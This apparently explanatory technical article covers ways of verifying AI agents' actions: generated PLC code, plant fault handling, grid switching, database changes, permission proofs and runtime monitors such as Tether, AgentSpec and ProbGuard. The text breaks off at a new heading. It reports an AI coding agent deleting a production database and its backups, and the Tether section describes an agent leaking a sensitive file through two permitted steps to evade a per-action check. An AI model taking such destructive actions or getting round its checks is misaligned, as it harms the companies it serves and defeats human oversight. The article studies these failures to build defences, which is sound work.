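Running the code can reveal errors that a compiler can't. In one refinery task, a setpoint had to be 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The first program SemaPLC wrote compiled but gave 2,500 in both cases. A test with low flow exposed the error, and the agent corrected it. On 65 tasks of this kind, each within an existing project, the outputs of SemaPLC's programs matched those of a reference program 52% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the best of the other systems. With GPT-5.5 the gap almost disappeared (65% against 64%), so better models may need less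 of this help.

These tests still leave out the machinery. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated conveyors, grippers and lifts. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the part.

GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of the easy and medium cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. It broke safety rules in 65% of the hard runs about moving machinery and 32% of those about handling materials. None of the four systems that add checking was consistently better than GPT-5.5 alone, and all four did worse on the hard cases about moving machinery.

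Agents4PLC wrote a program that passed its formal checks but waited forever in the simulated plant. The program would release a part only after the receiving device confirmed that it had the part, but the device could confirm this only after the release. The program passed because the generated properties it was checked against contained the same misunderstanding. A person who wrote the properties separately would have been more likely to catch the error.

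### Can a check improve an agent's response to a fault?

When equipment fails, a plant needs a new plan quickly. Vyas and Mercangöz tested 20 such situations in their acetone plant, including broken pumps, leaks and loss of cooling. Without an agent, the plant had to stop in 18 of them. The team then tried four language models with five ways of checking each proposed action:

- **No check:** the agent's action goes ahead if the control system can carry it out.
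- **Second opinion:** another call to the same language model reviews the action.
- **Digital twin:** a simulated copy of the plant runs for 30 minutes with the action and without it.
- **Fixed rules:** a program checks the agent's authority, its evidence and the required procedure. The language model's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence.
- **Rules and simulation:** the action must follow the fixed rules and also pass a 30-minute simulation.

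For two of the models, the table gives the number of situations in which the plant stopped. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the team tested it both with repeated decisions during a fault and with a decision only after a new event.

| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, new events only | Llama 3.2 3B, new events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second opinion | 11 | 6 | 15 |
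| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The two other models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had seven stops with almost every check. Each combination ran only once per situation, so differences of one or two stops may be chance. Llama, the weakest model, improved most clearly. The fixed rules may have helped it partly by forcing it to name a definite action, since without them it did nothing when a single pump failed.

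Simulation was most useful when an action had effects elsewhere in the plant. In one case, a drum was leaking and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 with no agent. With the digital twin, the agent instead lowered the feed rate and the demand on the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

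But the digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the plant stood still while the agent and the checker worked. Neither is possible with a real plant. When the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column fails, the plant stops after about seven minutes. The monitoring system needed two minutes to confirm this fault in a separate test, which would leave about five minutes for a decision. With Mistral 7B on the hardware used, a decision took 405 seconds on average, or nearly seven minutes, so it would have come too late.

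In the four loss-of-cooling situations, the team found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. The best plan may then be to call for help or shut down in a controlled way. An agent therefore needs to be able to propose a shutdown, and a checker shouldn't treat every shutdown as a failure.

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes an earlier system of this type. GPT-4o proposed changes to a process, which were tested on a digital twin using a set of rules before they took effect. The plant was again simulated, so neither study shows how such an agent would perform with real equipment.

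### Switching lines on a power grid

Grid operators already test plans by checking whether the grid would survive the loss of any one component, such as a line or a generator. Engineers call this standard test the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of components.

Suppose three identical lines supply a town that uses 180 megawatts, and each can carry 100. With all three in use, each carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, so the grid meets the N-1 criterion. An agent then plans to disconnect one line for maintenance. The remaining two would carry 90 megawatts each, and an ordinary simulation would show no problem. But if a storm broke one of them, the last line would have to carry all 180, so the plan fails the N-1 check.

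For a grid with 1,000 components, this check needs about 1,000 simulations after each switching step. That is manageable, and it covers the failure of any one component in the model. Covering every pair of failures would take 499,500 simulations. The result also depends on the demand forecast. If the town's demand rose to 210 megawatts, even the original three lines would fail the check, because losing one would leave 105 megawatts on each of the other two. As with the tank, the check should use the highest plausible demand.

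According to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), most agents for power grids rely on simulation software but don't make verification a separate step. One of the systems it compares runs N-1 studies, and another tests its corrections in an isolated copy of the grid. A third has the language model predict the result without a simulator.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) is about switching power lines during the power cuts that utilities use to prevent wildfires. The researchers trained a language model to imitate the plans of an optimization program, which can disconnect lines but not reconnect them. The model writes its plans in a fixed format that other software can easily read and check. The optimization program uses a simplified, linear description of the grid that ignores voltage problems, so its plans would still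 need to be checked in a fuller simulation.

The researchers want to support operators and their existing tools rather than replace them. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that studies the effects of connecting new power stations, and says agents for running power systems are still at an early stage.

### How reliable does a safety system have to be?

The international standard IEC 61508 sets targets for electronic safety systems in general, and a second, IEC 61511, applies the same approach to chemical plants and other process industries. Engineers estimate how much each safety function has to reduce a risk and give the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

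| Level | Chance of failure when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

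Suppose the ordinary controls would overfill a tank once every ten years, and a SIL 2 safety function that closes the inlet fails at most once in 100 attempts. The tank should then overflow no more than about once in 1,000 years. If an agent's mistakes would overfill the tank once a year, the same safety function would limit overflows only to about once in 100 years. An agent's plans therefore still need checking when the plant has a good safety system.

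Testing alone can't establish such low failure rates. As with simulated runs, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 3,000 years if the plant needs the function once a year. Engineers instead rely on known component failure rates, backup equipment and regular tests. A proof of the PLC program can rule out some logic errors, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a mechanical failure such as a stuck valve.

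An agent that responded correctly in 19 of 20 emergencies would fall within the range for SIL 1, but that wouldn't be enough to certify it. The standards also govern how engineers specify, design, test and change a safety function, and nobody can specify a language model's behaviour in the same detail. The protective functions in the acetone plant have no SIL either, because Vyas and Mercangöz chose them for a benchmark rather than through a formal hazard study.

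### Official guidance and current practice

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they are unreliable and can invent facts.

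For the other layers, the guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices them. New systems should first run on test equipment, then on more realistic setups that may include real controllers, and only then in production. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

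CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network instead of giving an AI system permanent access to the network. An agent could then study the plant's data and suggest a new target, which an operator would review and enter. This prevents the agent from acting directly, but it slows the response to a fault.

According to the advice, which is voluntary, international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing. The advice also describes where AI is used: language models typically run in business systems, while older kinds of machine learning monitor for faults closer to the equipment. The agents that manage faults or switch power lines would go well beyond these uses.

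Writing PLC code fits the advice better, because engineers can test a program before they install it. KUKA already uses SemaPLC in its own projects, where Tu and colleagues report that it cut development time by 45% on average. That figure comes from internal project reports and doesn't show whether the programs contain fewer errors. One engineer described finishing the code for an urgent order in a day. Engineers still test each program at the plant and put it into service themselves.

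## What can be verified before an agent changes a production data system?

A production data system holds the records a business is currently using, such as customer accounts, orders and payments. Engineers can copy such a system and test a change on the copy, which they can't do with a refinery or a busy road. They can also state many of the system's rules exactly. But a single command can change millions of records in seconds, and agents can now issue such commands.

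| Change | What can go wrong | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Schema migration (altering the structure of the tables) | The agent removes a column that a billing program still reads. | Schema check, test on a copy |
| Bulk update or deletion | The command matches more rows than anyone intended. | Dry run, transaction |
| Data pipeline (programs that build tables from other tables) | A run fails halfway and leaves a mix of old and new tables. | Type check, data branch |
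| Cloud configuration | A small edit makes the provider destroy a database and create an empty one. | Change preview |
| Permissions | A new rule gives the agent more access than it needs. | Proof |

### Previews and rehearsals

Schema and type checks compare structures without running the change. On Bauplan, a data platform designed for agents, each step of a pipeline declares what kind of table it needs and what kind it produces. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) describes these declarations as contracts that software can check in advance. Suppose one step produces a table of orders and the next needs its "amount" column. The check fails if an agent renames the column "total", but passes if the agent keeps the name and switches the values from dollars to cents, because both are numbers.

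A change preview lists what a tool is about to do. Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud services, reads files that describe the servers, networks and databases a company wants. Its "plan" command compares these files with what already exists, then lists everything Terraform would create, change or destroy. The preview is most valuable for edits that look harmless. For example, providers can't alter some settings of a running database, so Terraform replaces the whole database, and the preview marks the replacement. A short program can read the preview and reject any plan that would destroy a database.

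The preview shows what Terraform will request, but the provider may still reject a request. If that happens partway through, Terraform stops and the earlier changes stay in place. Some values, such as the address of a new server, don't exist until the change runs, so the preview can't show them.

A test on a copy runs the real change, so it can reveal problems in the data itself. For example, a migration that requires every customer to have a different email address will fail if two customers share one. A full-sized copy also shows how long the migration takes, which matters if customers can't place orders while it runs. But the copy contains the same private data as the original, so the agent's access to it needs the same limits.

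### A dry run that passes and a proof that fails

Suppose a company has a rule that nobody may delete an account with an unpaid balance. An operator asks an agent to clear out old accounts, and the agent proposes this command:

```
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE inactive OR closed;
```

A dry run lists the rows that the command would delete, without deleting them. Today's table has four accounts:

| Account | Inactive | Closed | Owes | Would the command delete it? |
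|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | no | no | $75 | no |
| 102 | yes | no | $0 | yes |
| 103 | no | yes | $0 | yes |
| 104 | yes | yes | $0 | yes |

None of the three accounts that the command would delete owes anything, so the dry run finds no violation. That result is correct for today's table, but the agent might schedule the command to run every night. The table will change, and a later run could delete an account that owes money.

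An SMT solver can search every account that the database could ever hold. Suppose the database rejects negative balances and won't let anyone mark an account inactive while it owes money. The solver then receives this problem:

```
(declare-const inactive Bool)
(declare-const closed Bool)
(declare-const owed Int)
(assert (>= owed 0))               ; no negative balances
(assert (=> inactive (= owed 0)))  ; inactive accounts owe nothing
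(assert (or inactive closed))      ; the command deletes this account
(assert (> owed 0))                ; the account has an unpaid balance
(check-sat)
```

All the conditions can be true at once, for example when inactive = false, closed = true and owed = 40. These values describe a closed account that owes 40 dollars, but any positive amount would also satisfy the conditions. This could easily happen if a customer closes an account before paying the last bill.

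The agent can repair the command by deleting only accounts that owe nothing:

```
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE (inactive OR closed) AND owed = 0;
```

The solver must now find a balance that is both zero and greater than zero. No such balance exists, which proves that the new command follows the rule. The proof uses only one account, but it covers a table of any size because the command checks each row separately.

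The proof still depends on what the model includes. If the real balances are in a separate billing system, the "owed" column may be out of date. Deleting an account may also delete its invoices if the database links the two, but this model doesn't include invoices. The solver can also raise a false alarm. If the company never closes an account before the customer pays, the 40-dollar account can't exist, but the solver can't rule it out until someone adds that rule as a condition. It would be safest for the database to enforce the condition too.

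For a deletion that happens only once, a transaction is better than either method. A transaction groups commands so that they all take effect or none do. The agent's software can start a transaction, run the original deletion and inspect the rows it removed. If any of those rows show money owed, the software rolls the transaction back, and other users never see the deletion. Until the transaction ends, the database stops other programs from changing those rows, so nobody can add a charge after the check but before the deletion is final. For that one run, the check is sound and complete and doesn't need a model of the database. The proof is more useful when the same command will run every night or on hundreds of customers' databases.

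Transactions have limits too. Other programs that need the same rows have to wait until the transaction ends, which is fine for an automatic test that takes a second but not for a person who takes an hour to review the result. A transaction also normally covers only one database. And some databases, including MySQL, make most schema changes permanent immediately, so a transaction can't undo a bad migration.

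### Working on a branch of the data

Companies often analyze their data in a lakehouse, a system that keeps tables as files in cloud storage and lets many programs work on them. In *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2025) argue that the methods databases use to isolate transactions can't simply be copied to a lakehouse, because a lakehouse separates storage from computing and its pipelines mix several programming languages.

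*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bauplan's alternative, which borrows from Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. A commit records which version of every table was current at one moment. A branch is a pointer to a commit, so creating a branch copies no data. An agent can change tables on its branch while everyone else keeps using the main version. A merge then publishes all the agent's changes at once.

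For example, a pipeline might update a table called Parent, use it to update Child, then use Child to update Grandchild. If the run fails after the first step, the lakehouse contains a new Parent and two old tables that no longer match it. Each table is valid by itself, so checking them separately would find nothing wrong. Bauplan runs the pipeline on a temporary branch and merges it only if the whole run succeeds. After a failure, the main version is unchanged, and engineers can examine the failed branch to find the cause.

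Creating a branch is fast enough for agents that try many approaches. Customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and 95% of them take about 80 milliseconds or less. In the company's own benchmark, similar features from its competitors Snowflake and Databricks were 100 times slower. About one in 10,000 attempted merges had a conflict. These figures measure speed and convenience, but not how often bad data still reached the main version.

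*Skill Issues* (2026) describes Bauplan's branches as a way to prevent unverified AI code from reaching production. But a branch only delays publication, so the protection depends on the check before the merge. In Sheng and colleagues' example code, this check is a function called "verification_passed", which the customer has to write. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) describes a prototype in which an agent repairs a failed pipeline and a fixed program then decides whether the result is safe to merge. If such a program tested only for the right columns and no empty values, it would pass a table with half its rows missing.

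People can also review each merge, but Sheng and colleagues expect agents to produce changes faster than people can check them. A partial solution is to let agents try several repairs on separate branches and have a program compare the results, so a person reviews only the best repair.

Sheng and colleagues found an error in the branching system itself when they described its rules in Alloy, a tool that searches small models for counterexamples. A failed run leaves its temporary branch open with a new Parent and an old Child. If a second agent starts a branch from there and later merges it into the main version, it publishes the mismatch that the temporary branch was meant to isolate. Forbidding agents to branch from a temporary branch would prevent this, but such branches could also let agents resume a failed run without repeating the finished steps. The team leaves the choice for future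 work.

### Proving that a permission is narrow enough

Permissions are easier to prove things about than most other parts of a data system, because their rules are already written in a formal language. Amazon Web Services (AWS) IAM Access Analyzer uses automated reasoning to work out who can reach a customer's resources. S3 Block Public Access also uses automated reasoning, to check whether a storage area is open to the internet (Pogorelec, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, 2026).

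To check a change, a prover compares the new policy with a boundary that it must not exceed. The question for the solver is whether any request x satisfies

New(x) ∧ ¬Boundary(x)

where New(x) means that the new policy allows the request and Boundary(x) means that the boundary does. Suppose the boundary lets an agent send data only to addresses that begin with "/reports/". Someone proposes a policy that allows every address beginning with "/reports", and leaves off the final slash. The two look almost the same, but the solver could return "/reports-archive/delete-all" as an address that only the new policy allows. With the slash restored, no such address exists. The proof covers an unlimited number of possible addresses, including ones that nobody has created yet.

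Amazon also created Cedar, a language for writing permissions, which has since joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, according to InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* (2026). In Cedar, the rule about unpaid balances might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"cleanup",
  action == Action::"deleteAccount",
  resource
) when { resource.closed && resource.owed == 0 };
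```

Cedar has no loops, so it avoids the undecidability that affects ordinary programs. The Cedar project describes it as the first policy language designed from the start for formal verification. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites a set of Cedar analysis tools that AWS announced in June 2025. The tools include a compiler that translates policies for the solver. It is verified in the proof language Lean, which makes translation errors less likely.

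NVIDIA uses similar methods in OpenShell, its software for running agents in a restricted environment. In September 2026, *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presented a prover that checks changes to the permissions of long-running agents, and traced the approach to the work at AWS. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, the prover either proves that the permissions stay within a boundary or identifies a specific action that exceeds it. In November, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gave the reasons for adopting Cedar: an algorithm can always compare two policies, the language is an open standard, and it offers a way to add rules about time.

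Agents can also ask for more access. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, when OpenShell blocks an agent's request, the agent can propose a narrow change to its network policy. A developer outside the agent's environment then approves or rejects the change. People often approve an agent's plans too easily, so a concrete example of what the new policy would allow should help them more than the policy's text.

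AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released as a preview in December 2026, combines several of these checks. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents and its records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between the rules and for ways the agent could reach resources it isn't approved to use. Before a team accepts a rule change, Greenlight shows which recorded calls the change would have blocked. This replay has the same weakness as the dry run on today's accounts, since the records may not include the call that matters. Pogorelec reports that Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics plan to use the service, but gives no results.

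A proof about permissions doesn't show that an agent will use its access well. An agent that may delete any closed account with no debt can still delete a thousand that should have been kept. The proof also applies only to requests that are checked against the policy, so if the agent can connect to the database directly, the Cedar rule above won't stop its commands.

The policy must also receive correct facts. Oracle's published design for checking agents' cloud changes includes a rule that nobody may delete a production resource without an approved change request. If an engineer forgot to label a production server as "production", the rule would not apply to it, and the check would allow the deletion. Oracle acknowledges that the check depends on accurate facts and doesn't prove that the AI model or the whole system is correct.

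### Two permitted steps that leak a file

Most permission proofs consider one action at a time. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can get around such a check. A company forbids its agent to send a sensitive list of servers to an outside website but lets it upload status reports there. The agent can still leak the list through two permitted actions, by copying it into the report file and then uploading the report.

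Tether, developed mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, prevents this by labelling files, much as CaMeL labels values. When the list is copied into the report, the report also receives the list's "sensitive" label. Tether then blocks the agent from uploading the report, although it would have allowed the identical command before the copy. The label follows the data through any number of intermediate files.

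It is hard to tell in advance what a command will do, because a short command can start a long program. Tether therefore runs each command provisionally:

1. The command runs on a temporary layer over the real files, so the originals don't change.
2. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system and works out which files it read, copied or changed.
3. It holds each outgoing network request until it has compared everything the command has done so far with the policy.
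4. If the policy allows all of it, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

This makes Tether a runtime monitor rather than a check of the whole plan. The team used Lean to prove in advance that its 24-rule policy has seven properties, which hold for sequences of actions of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context, the text the model works from, if none was there at the start.

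Nobody has proved that Tether always interprets a command correctly. The team tested its interpretation by generating workflows with known effects and by using a language model to attack the system. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and never against the third. The first version missed hard links, which give one file two names, among other things.

The team then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a language model reviews each command. They ran Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default instructions and once with Tether's policy added.

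| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: false alarms | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks and raised false alarms on 4.7% of the harmless runs. On LinuxArena, the language model with Tether's policy missed only two of 145 attacks and raised far fewer false alarms, so Tether's advantage is smaller there than it is overall.

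The 100% figure also covers only runs in which Tether could interpret every action. It excludes attacks that break no rule about files or networks, such as adding malicious code to a file that the agent may edit. The team counts 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other as ones that can be judged only by reading the content. The researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it may raise more false alarms on new tasks.

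Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files, and 17 from reading sensitive files. A false alarm about reading can happen when an agent searches every file on the computer for a word, because Tether counts them all as read. Real attacks are rare, so most runs that Tether blocked in everyday use would be harmless.

Tether's main gap for production data is that it doesn't model database queries. It can block all connections to a database, but it can't distinguish a command that deletes only paid-up accounts from one that deletes every account. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding database-specific actions so that labels could follow individual tables and records.

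### One call that deleted the backups

In April 2026, a company's founder said that an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus, had deleted the company's entire production database and all its backups with one API call to a cloud provider. Lambert (2026) recounts the case in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* and blames such accidents on relying on the model to restrain itself. Instructions in a prompt compete with everything else the model has learned, and may drop out of a long conversation.

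The checks in this section would have done unequally well against that call:

| Check | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Change preview | Only if the agent had made one and a person or program had acted on it. |
| Database transaction | No. The agent deleted the database itself, so there was nothing left to roll back. |
| Data branch | Not if the files behind the branches were in the deleted storage. |
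| Tether | Only if its policy blocked the provider's address. Its rules cover where a request goes, not whether the request reads or deletes. |
| Permission proof | Yes, if the boundary said that the agent can't delete backups and the agent had no other way in. |

The permission proof fits this case best, because the prover would have returned this call as a counterexample before the agent started work. But someone would have had to think of the rule first, and the proof would have to cover every password and access key the agent could reach, including any left in a forgotten file. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell reduces this risk by keeping real credentials outside the agent's environment and adding them to a request only after it passes the checks. It can also let an agent read data through a service while blocking it from making changes there.

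A simpler precaution, which requires no proof, is for the company to keep a second backup with another provider, under credentials that the agent never receives, so that no single call can delete everything.

### What a rollback can't undo

A backup restores data, but it doesn't reverse what the data caused. Three kinds of effect are especially hard to undo:

- **Messages.** Restoring a database doesn't recall an email to 10,000 customers. It may even erase the record that the email went out, so that the agent sends it again.
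- **Payments.** A company can ask for its money back, but the recipient may refuse or may already have spent it. If the restored database no longer contains the payment, the company may also pay twice.
- **Disclosures.** A company can replace a leaked password. It can't make anyone forget a leaked medical record.

Provisional execution doesn't solve this problem. A command that downloads a file and then processes it can't continue until the server replies, so Tether has to forward the download request while the command is still running. If a later step breaks a rule, Tether can discard the changed files but can't take back the request. Similarly, reverting a table on Bauplan doesn't reverse a decision that someone has already made using it.

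Engineers can often move such effects to the end of a plan. The agent writes its emails to a table of outgoing messages, inside the same transaction or branch as its other changes, instead of sending each one immediately. A checker can then examine the emails and recipients, and a separate program sends them only after the changes have passed. This doesn't work if the agent needs an answer to one email before it can write the next. Each message then needs its own check before it goes out. For such steps, Oracle's design requires a person to approve specified irreversible operations.

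## What if the world changes or the plan is revised after the check?

A pre-execution check uses the facts available when it runs. Suppose an agent plans to move a customer to a later flight by cancelling the old booking and then making a new one. The checker confirms that the later flight has one free seat and passes the plan. If someone else buys that seat a few seconds later, the agent will cancel the old booking and then find that it can't make the new one.

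If the world changes after the check, the plan has what programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Revising the plan causes a similar problem, because the proof covers only the version that was checked.

### How long does a check stay valid?

Suppose each step of a 50-step plan has an independent 1% chance of encountering a state that the model did not allow for. The probability that every step goes as expected is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so there is about a 39% chance that at least one step will break the assumptions the plan was checked under.

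| Chance of a surprise at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

To keep the risk for a 50-step plan below 1%, the chance at each step would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

A surprise doesn't necessarily cause harm, but after one, the proof no longer guarantees anything about the rest of the plan. Real surprises tend to cluster. A colleague who edits one customer record during the run will probably edit several, so for the same average rate of surprises, more plans will finish without one and the others will have several each.

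### Keeping the check up to date

One remedy is to record the conditions each step relies on and check them just before the step runs. The table shows these conditions for the laboratory robot's repaired plan, in which the heater may be on only while the lid is closed.

| Next step | Precondition | What the rest of the plan also relies on |
|---|---|---|
| load | lid open, sample outside | heater off |
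| close lid | lid open | sample inside, heater off |
| heater on | sample inside, heater off | lid closed |
| heater off | heater on | lid closed, sample hot |
| open lid | lid closed | heater off, sample hot |

A program can fill in the last column by working backwards from the end of the plan. It collects everything the later steps, the rule and the goal need, except what a step in between will provide.

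Suppose a technician opens the lid just after the robot has closed it. The precondition of "heater on" still holds, because this heater works with the lid open, so a robot that checked only preconditions would break the rule. A robot that also checked the recorded assumption "lid closed" would find it false and stop.

The results of actions need testing too. Soteria, a framework by He and colleagues, verifies an agent's plan before any tool call, but its proof relies on a contract for each tool that describes what the tool returns. During the run, Soteria compares every actual result with the contract and aborts if they differ, because the proof relied on a wrong description of the tool.

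Even a check made just before an action leaves a short gap in which the data can change. A transaction can close that gap within a single database. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes another precaution, for agents that serve customers. The system gives each snapshot of the relevant data a revision number. A customer's confirmation is valid for one exact action at one revision, and the agent can use it only once. If a customer agrees to pay $20 for an exchange and the price then rises to $30, the agent has to ask again. The system also records each approved action before sending it, so the agent can't repeat a payment when it doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded.

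Another remedy is to check the plan in short segments. An agent could divide a 50-step plan into five segments of ten steps and look at the current state before checking each one. The chance of at least one surprise in the whole plan is still 39%, but the chance that any given segment departs from what its check assumed is only 10%, and the agent updates those assumptions before the next check.

Checking a plan one short segment at a time can miss conflicts between early and late steps, such as the one that would waste the robot's only dose of reagent. It is therefore better to check the whole plan first, then recheck the remaining steps at each segment boundary. A car with a fail-safe trajectory has an added safeguard, because every segment it starts includes a verified way to stop.

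Any revision to the plan needs a new check, even if the revision is a repair. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and the agent proposes to spend another 70. A program can reduce this to 40 and prove that the new amount is allowed. But if another agent spends 10 units in the meantime, 40 is too much, so the repaired action has to go through the normal check too. When the team tried this method on 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, it found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The method isn't yet part of the live system.

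Rechecking a revised plan can reuse part of the earlier check. Soteria builds large plans from smaller ones, such as a cancellation procedure and a refund procedure, each with its own contract. The proof of the large plan uses only these contracts, so if an agent rewrites the refund procedure and the new version still meets its contract, the larger proof should remain valid.

If an assumption fails and the agent has no verified alternative, it should stop in a state known to be safe. Reaching that state may take further actions, since a robot that freezes could leave a heater on, and an agent that halts after cancelling a flight leaves the customer with no booking. Changing the order of the steps can help. If the agent reserves the new seat before cancelling the old one, the customer has a booking wherever the plan stops.

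### What a monitor can and can't judge

A runtime monitor can catch surprises that an early check missed, but Dantas and colleagues note that it can't check steps the agent hasn't written yet. For example, it can confirm that an airline's policy allows a cancellation, but not that the customer will end up with a flight, because that depends on what the agent does next.

A verified plan also gives the agent a way to continue after the monitor blocks an action. Soteria shows the agent its plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results rule them out. The agent can then choose another route from the steps that remain. When He and colleagues tested this combination on 207 tasks with four language models, no run broke a rule, and the success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's for each model and benchmark.

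### AgentSpec: rules triggered by actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a simple language for monitoring rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. A rule for the laboratory robot might look like this:

```
rule @closed_lid
trigger heater_on
check lid_open
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to turn on the heater, AgentSpec runs a short function that tests whether the lid is open. If it is, AgentSpec stops the agent. A rule can instead have AgentSpec ask the user for permission, prompt the language model to reconsider, or carry out a fixed action such as closing the lid.

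Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three areas:

| Agent | Result with AgentSpec |
|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | The rules caught over 90% of risky programs. |
| Controls a simulated household robot | The agent carried out no hazardous instructions, compared with up to 79% in some categories without the rules. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. |
| Drives a simulated car | The car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios that had previously led to violations. |

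The checks took only milliseconds. The team wrote the rules using detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that AgentSpec can express rules for known hazards, but not how well those rules would catch new ones. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, did less well, catching 87% of risky programs and 71% of household hazards and preventing violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

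### ProbGuard: a warning before the violation

Some dangers build up gradually. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. No single action breaks this rule, but the robot can break it by turning on the stove, leaving to fetch a parcel, and getting delayed.

ProbGuard estimates the risk from records of earlier runs. It first reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In one set of records, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, so ProbGuard sets the probability of that change at about 17%. (The published version adjusts such counts slightly to allow for changes that are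 possible but never occurred in the records.)

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. ProbGuard uses this model to calculate the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, it would intervene if the probability were 0.86.

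The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In one version, ProbGuard stopped the agent when the risk was too high. In another, it added a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent continue.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
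| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. The warning did better on both measures than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. Stopping at 0.9 was safest, but the agent finished only about one task in ten.

Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations as much as 15.84 seconds ahead. But the warning time varied widely across the seven scenarios, and in one it was only 0.01 seconds. At 0.7, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 100%, so warnings at that setting would be useless.

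ProbGuard learned each model from only 30 runs. Its formal accuracy guarantee would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks, and sometimes far more. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts that the model leaves out. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after several interruptions, a model that includes only the current state won't account for this. The recorded runs can also go out of date, for example if a developer replaces the agent's language model.

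### Agent-C: generating only permitted calls

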